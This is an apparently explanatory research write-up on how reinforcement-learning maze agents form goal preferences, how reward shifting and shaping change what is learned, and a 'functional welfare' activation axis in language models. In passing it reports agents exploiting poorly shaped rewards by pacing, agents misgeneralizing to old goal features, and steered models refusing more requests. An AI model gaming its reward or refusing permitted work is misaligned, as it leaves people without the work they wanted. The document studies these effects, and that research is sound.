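A three-stage pipeline could test whether agents show *overexpectation*, which Gershman describes in animals. Two cues that each predict a reward lose strength when they appear together with the same single reward, because their combined prediction is larger than the reward. Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond, then a black cross, then a red cross. Before the last stage, the model's predicted value for the red cross is 1.84 (0.81 for red plus 1.03 for crosses), which is above the target of 1.43. Training on the red cross should therefore lower the value of red to 0.68 and the value of crosses to 0.76.

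It would be surprising if rewarding an agent for reaching red crosses weakened its preference for both red objects and crosses. If that happened, the target value would describe a real feature of how these agents learn. Otherwise, the entropy term probably only keeps the model's values finite.

### What a distractor adds

With a distractor in the maze, the agent has three options. Let $\Pi_g$, $\Pi_d$ and $\Pi_0$ be the probabilities that it goes to the goal, the distractor or neither. The gradient becomes

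$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} J = \Big(1+\tau\log\tfrac{1-\Pi_g}{\Pi_g}\Big)\,\Pi_g\,\Big[(1-\Pi_g)\,S^{\top}\phi_g - \Pi_d\,S^{\top}\phi_d\Big]$$

The second term in the square brackets pushes down the distractor's features in proportion to how often the agent goes to the distractor. It does so even though the agent isn't punished for going there, because the model counts each visit as a missed chance to reach the goal. As the agent learns to ignore the distractor, $\Pi_d$ approaches zero, and so does this term.

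Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the bracket can also be written as

$$\Pi_0\,S^{\top}\phi_g + \Pi_d\,S^{\top}(\phi_g-\phi_d)$$

The left-hand term is the same kind of update as in a maze with no distractor, and it dominates when the agent often fails to reach either object. The right-hand term depends only on how the two objects differ, because any feature they share cancels out. An agent that always reaches one of the two objects therefore learns only from the differences between them.

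For example, suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and all weights start at zero. All three outcomes are equally likely at first, so the goal's features get a push of 2/3 and the distractor's get −1/3. Red is a feature of both objects, so its net push is 1/3. With the fitted matrix, crosses then gain value about six times as fast as red, compared with about twice as fast without a distractor. A distractor of the same colour should therefore make an agent rely much more on shape, at least early in training.

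### How closely the model predicts choices

The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 entries in the saliency matrix, the temperature and the starting weight. Brown and Young fitted one set of these to all 298 agents. For each agent, they simulated 100 gradient steps per training stage and predicted how often it would reach A, B or neither in each of the 276 test pairs. They scored the predictions by their average *KL divergence* from the observed frequencies,

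$$D = \sum_k \hat p_k \log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k}$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the observed frequency of outcome *k* and $q_k$ is the predicted one. A perfect prediction scores zero.

They also fitted several variants. One ignores the order of the stages and another uses only the last stage. A third lets no feature affect another, and a fourth adds values for combinations of features but, like the third, leaves out the cross-effects:

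| Model | All 298 agents | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds feature combinations | 0.161 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

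The lowest loss any Boltzmann-rational model could have reached on all the agents is 0.092. Reaching it requires giving every object its own value for every agent, which takes 7,152 numbers fitted directly to the choices. Latent policy gradients uses 57 numbers and closes 79% of the gap between uniform guessing and this limit.

When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, the loss was almost the same (0.153), so overfitting is not a serious concern. The two right-hand columns show harder tests, in which the model had to predict the results of a kind of training it had not been fitted to. A model fitted only to single-stage agents had about half the loss of uniform guessing on two-stage agents. This is good evidence that the same learning rule applies in both stages.

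Because the loss can be hard to interpret, Brown and Young also counted how often the model identified the object that an agent favoured, excluding near-ties. The model was right 88% of the time when they included null outcomes, and 79% of the time when they removed null outcomes and compared only the two objects. The lower figure better measures how well the model predicts preferences, because an agent's tendency to reach no object partly reflects its ability.

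### How much the order explains

The model that ignores order does almost as well, with a loss of 0.153 instead of 0.151, because it can still use both goals, and most of the difference between agents comes from which goals they had. Order has a strong effect only when two goals share a feature, and many of the 298 agents had only one goal or two goals with no shared feature. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain a small part of the overall variation, and that their model may not yet fully capture them.

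An average over all agents is an insensitive test for such an effect. A more informative test would compare the two models only on pairs of pipelines that have the same two goals in opposite orders and share one feature, because a model that ignores order must make the same prediction for both members of a pair. The full model's advantage does grow in the test on two-stage agents (0.185 against 0.202), but Brown and Young give no margin of error for that comparison.

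The remaining errors have at least two sources. If each agent gets its own value for every feature, but an object's value must still be the sum of its colour and shape values, the lowest possible loss is 0.125. More than half of the gap between the model and the best possible fit therefore comes from the assumption that feature values add up. An agent might value red crosses much more than the sum of its values for red and for crosses.

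Among the variants without effects between different features, adding feature combinations improved the predictions, lowering the score from 0.177 to 0.161. The obvious next step would be a model with both feature combinations and effects between different features.

### What one seed per pipeline leaves open

The rest of the gap comes from predicting an agent's feature values from its training history. Some of it may be impossible to close, because latent policy gradients makes one prediction for each pipeline, and agents with the same history may differ. Brown and Young trained one agent per pipeline, so they could not measure how large these differences are.

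In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, some agents preferred a red line and others a green one, although only their random seeds differed. A model based only on training history would predict the same choice for all of them, so it could match their average preference while being wrong about nearly every agent with a strong preference.

Brown and Young tested many combinations of goals, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than a forecast for any one agent. Retraining even a dozen of the pipelines from the first stage, with ten seeds each, would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance and whether a new feature is blocked in every agent or only in most.

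All the agents used PPO and the same convolutional network. DQN could give different results because it keeps learning from stored experience. If that experience included episodes from the first stage, the agent would keep training on the old goal after the new one appeared, so the order of the stages should matter less. The mazes also suit the model, since every object has one colour and one shape. Goals that don't divide so neatly into features would need a different formula for value. Brown and Young's framework allows this, but they have not tried it.

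## Rewards, penalties and step costs

Brown and Young used the same rewards, +1 for the goal and −0.1 for other steps, whichever object was the goal. They could have used other numbers that ranked the outcomes the same way, for example a reward of 0 for the goal and a penalty for everything else. Whether such a change alters the best policy depends largely on whether the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Even when the best policy stays the same, the change can affect how the agent learns.

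### Scaling and shifting

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every reward by a positive constant *k* and then adds a constant *b* at every step. An episode of *T* steps that used to have a return of G now has a return of

$$G' = kG + bT$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant *k* scales all returns equally, so the policy with the highest return stays the same. Adding a constant *b* to the reward at each step is certain to preserve that policy only if the episode length *T* is the same for every policy. If the agent can end the episode by reaching an object, a negative *b* favours short episodes and a positive *b* favours long ones.

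With a discount factor γ, adding a constant *b* to the reward at every step changes the return of a *T*-step episode by $b(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which approaches $b/(1-\gamma)$ as *T* grows. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) use this limit in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* to show that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged. Their argument applies to tasks that never end, but not to a maze that ends at the goal.

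A proof on a Dublin City University website covers the simplest case, in which the agent receives *r* after a good event and a smaller reward *s* at all other times. One action has the value *cr* + *ds* and another has the value *er* + *fs*, where the multipliers measure how often each reward arrives, with less weight on later arrivals. In a task that never ends, *c* + *d* = *e* + *f*, so the difference between the two values is (*c* − *e*)(*r* − *s*). So the better action is the one that brings more of the good event, whether the rewards are 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 10 and 9.

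### Two objects at different distances

Take a maze in which object A pays 1 and is five steps away, while object B pays 0.6 and is two steps away. Reaching either one ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 200 steps. The experimenter can also attach a payment to every step that doesn't reach an object. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Payment per step | Go to A | Go to B | Avoid both | Best |
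|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| −0.1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | −20 | A |
| −0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | −40 | B |
| +0.1 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 20 | Avoid both |

A gives 0.4 more reward than B but takes three more steps to reach, so A is the better choice only when the step cost is below 0.4/3, or about 0.13. An experimenter who saw agents go to B at a higher step cost might conclude that they preferred B, although the same kind of agent would have gone to A if the step cost had been low enough.

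The bonus has a much larger effect because it can accumulate for 200 steps. Any bonus above about 0.005 per step makes avoiding both objects better than going straight to A. An agent that could count its steps would do even better by waiting until the last step to take A, for a return of 20.9. Brown and Young's network takes only the maze as input, so it could not time this.

Discounting also penalizes delay. With Brown and Young's discount factor of 0.95 and a step cost of 0.1, going to A is worth about 0.44 and going to B is worth about 0.47, so B is already the better choice. Experimenters therefore have to consider the step cost and the discount factor together.

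Changing the objects' rewards can change the best policy even if their order stays the same. If the experimenter squared the two rewards, A's would stay at 1 and B's would fall to 0.36. At a step cost of 0.2, going to A would return 0.2 and going to B 0.16, which reverses the earlier result. Clipping can also change the best policy. The Atari conversions described earlier turn each reward into −1, 0 or +1 by default, so both objects would give a reward of 1 and a step cost of 0.1 would become 1. Going to B would then return 0 and going to A −3, so the agent should go to B, although A was the better choice before clipping.

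### When the agent can choose neither

Rewarding one object and penalizing the other also have different effects if the agent can decline both. Suppose there is no step cost and an episode without a choice gives zero reward. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the agent should go to A. If it is 0 for A and −1 for B, avoiding both is as good as going to A, so training gives the agent no reason to look for A. A's reward is 1 higher than B's in both cases, so an agent that had to take one of them should always take A.

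Switching from gains to losses could therefore increase null outcomes without changing which object the agent favours. The driving agents trained on penalties alone could similarly avoid many penalties by driving slowly. To compare gains with losses, an experimenter should either make every episode last the same number of steps and require a choice, or count the null outcomes separately.

Scaling the rewards can change how often an agent makes the better choice, even though it doesn't change the best policy. In Brown and Young's mathematical model, for example, the entropy term stops training when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the reward doubled and τ stayed at 0.698, the goal's value would rise from 1.43 to 2.87 and the predicted chance of reaching a lone goal would rise from 81% to 95%. In a choice test, this would look like a stronger preference. Some PPO implementations rescale their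 updates automatically, which should reduce the effect.

### Changes that never alter the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of extra rewards that is safe in any environment. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each move from *s* to a new state *s*′:

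$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the potential that one step adds is the potential that the next step subtracts. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, every policy gains the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀). Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from scaling and shifting the reward, any change not based on a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about it.

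Designers often want to reward an agent for approaching a goal. In the maze above, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps to A. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.1 for each step towards A and loses 0.1 for each step away, so it gains nothing by walking back and forth. If the designer rewarded steps towards A but didn't penalize steps away, the agent could collect about 10 by pacing for 200 steps, compared with 1.5 for going directly to A. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential.

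The shaping reward on the final step needs care. Suppose B is in the opposite direction from A. The first step towards B takes the agent from five steps away from A to six, for a penalty of 0.1. The second step reaches B, where the potential goes from −0.6 to 0, so the agent receives a reward of 0.6. This gives both routes the same total of 0.5, though a large reward for reaching B may seem odd when the shaping is meant to guide the agent to A. If the designer instead gave the second step another penalty of 0.1 for moving away from A, the total for B would be 0.7 lower than for A. That would be enough to make A the better choice even at a step cost of 0.2.

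The theorem also shows how to make a step cost harmless. With γ = 0.95, a constant potential of 2 gives 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.1 on every ordinary step. On the step that ends the episode, the potential drops to zero and the agent receives a penalty of 2. Discounted to the start of the episode, these penalties total −2 whether it ends early or late, so they give the agent no extra reason to hurry. Without discounting, a constant potential produces no step cost, so an ordinary step cost is never in the safe class.

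### The same optimum, learned differently

*Q-values* are the returns that an agent such as DQN predicts for each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward produces the same updates as starting the Q-values at the potential. A step cost of 0.1, with the matching penalty at the end of the episode, is therefore equivalent to starting every Q-value 2 points higher.

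Sun and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks, whose estimates usually start near zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, shifting every reward by −0.1 lowers the true values in an unending task by 2, so actions the agent has not tried look about 2 points better than they are. Each time the agent tries one, its estimate for that action falls and another untried action looks more attractive. A shift of +0.1 makes untried actions look about 2 points worse than they are, so the agent tends to stay with actions it already knows.

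One test of reward shifting used a grid world where the agent started in one corner and earned +1 only for reaching the opposite corner. A negative shift made Q-learning much faster and helped it outperform a standard method that gives bonuses for visiting rarely seen states. A positive shift was useful in *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot check whether an untried action is as good as it looks. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also discusses shifting as a way to help a Q-network escape a poor strategy when adjusting a search algorithm's settings.

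Policy-gradient agents, including most of the maze agents, don't choose actions by comparing Q-values, but a shift can still affect them. Consider an agent trained with REINFORCE that goes to A or B with equal probability, for returns of 1 and 0.6, in episodes of fixed length. The update to its log-odds of choosing A, leaving out the learning rate, is:

| Returns for A and B | Update after choosing A | Update after choosing B | Average |
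|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0 and −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The average update is the same, so in the long run both agents should learn to choose A. But an agent that happens to try B a few times becomes more likely to choose it again under the first set of returns, and less likely under the second. A critic that has learned to predict the average return removes most of this difference. Early in training, the critic has not yet learned to do this, so the shift could still influence which preference forms first.

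People also learn differently from gains and losses. Lin, Cabrera-Haro and Reuter-Lorenz (2020) combined several experiments in which people chose between two pictures. In one pair, the better picture won money 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the second pair, the better picture lost money 20% of the time and the other 80%. The second pair is the first with the same amount subtracted from every outcome, yet people learned to choose the better picture more reliably when it brought gains. A simple learning model that treats gains and losses alike produces the same pattern, so the difference need not come from a special psychological effect of losses. The model's estimates start at zero, and it stops choosing a losing picture before it has learned how bad that picture is, so the two estimates stay close together. The extra switching that helps an agent explore a large maze is a disadvantage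 when the task is to settle on one of two options.

### Language models in emoji mazes

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reward and punishment change a language model's internal activity. They trained several models to move through emoji mazes, choosing one of four directions at each step. One emoji brought a reward, another brought a punishment, and a third marked ordinary path. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler, a rolodex and a receipt. Africa's *functional-wellbeing* repeats the experiment with the original method and lists the reward values as +20 for the rewarded tile, −10 for the punished tile and −0.1 for each step on the path.

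To find an internal direction for each outcome, Han and colleagues averaged the model's activity before moves to each kind of tile and subtracted the average for the other two:

$$v_{\text{reward}} = \bar a_{\text{reward}} - \tfrac12\left(\bar a_{\text{punish}} + \bar a_{\text{path}}\right)$$

They calculated $v_{\text{punish}}$ in the same way. The two directions were nearly opposite. Africa reports a cosine of about −0.85 for the angle between them in the original study. A cosine of −1 would mean they were exactly opposite, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

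Some of this opposition comes from the formula. If the three averages formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine would be −0.5 even though reward and punishment had no special relationship. Han and colleagues therefore also subtracted only the path average from the reward and punishment averages. With this formula, equally spaced averages would give a cosine of +0.5, but the directions still pointed in opposite ways. This is good evidence that the models represent the path as lying somewhere between reward and punishment.

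In Africa's replication, the cosine for Qwen3-14B fell from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later, so the opposition developed as the model learned the maze. For the smaller Qwen3-4B it reached −0.54, barely beyond the −0.5 that an equilateral triangle would give. Llama-3.1-8B never mastered the maze and ended at +0.09. Africa suggests that the opposition appears only in models that learn the task, but this is still a guess, because only one model failed and it came from a different family.

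Han and colleagues also swapped the emojis' roles, so that one model learned to seek the tile another learned to avoid. The effects remained, so they cannot come from what the models already associated with a ruler or a rolodex. An experimenter would use the same control for two balls or two maze objects. The results also held across model families, sizes and training algorithms.

The directions also had effects outside the maze. The researchers added the punishment direction to a model's activity, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese direction in their maze network. The model then described itself more negatively, expressed more uncertainty, refused more requests and kept going back over its reasoning. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the model's activity pointed more towards the reward direction when its answer was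 correct, even among answers given with similar confidence.

Adding these directions also worked in models that had never trained on the maze, including some that had only been pretrained on text. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They call this representation a "functional welfare" axis, but do not claim that the model experiences anything. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B by giving it examples of reinforcement learning in its prompt. Pushing the model's activations towards high value along that direction suppressed self-correction, which fits the maze results.

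However, most of the effects also appeared when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example outputs. Learning which moves are good may therefore be enough to produce these effects without a reward signal.

The experiment also does not show whether a penalty affects a model differently from a smaller gain. The training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, compares the return from each attempt with the average for a group of attempts, so adding 10 to every return would not change the comparison. "Punished" therefore means worse than the model's other attempts, whatever the sign of the reward. A maze with only rewarded and path tiles would help test this. If activity before a move to the path shifted towards the old punishment direction, that direction would represent the worse outcome rather than a penalty as such. Han also did not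 know whether the axis tracks the total reward of a path through the maze or only the kind of tile at its end.

Adding a direction to a model's activity may exaggerate what happens in normal use. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, which Africa co-wrote, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reproduced the axis in Gemma 3 27B, then rejected the model's answers to ordinary requests. After four rejections, an automated judge rated the model's frustration at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations, and the model's activity moved towards the punishment end of the axis. But in reviewing the wider evidence, Jhaveri and colleagues note that ordinary inputs produce weaker and less consistent states than editing a model's activity does.

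In new situations, Brown and Young's agents from earlier sections went on seeking features of their old goals, whereas training the language models on emoji seems to have mainly affected their confidence, tone and persistence. Han said that the team had not rigorously studied whether the models sought the rewarded emoji elsewhere, and that the results were unclear but looked like a null result, so the model probably doesn't "like" the emoji outside the maze. Researchers could test this by forcing the trained models to choose between the two emoji in an unrelated task, and checking whether the choice reverses in models trained with the emoji's roles swapped.
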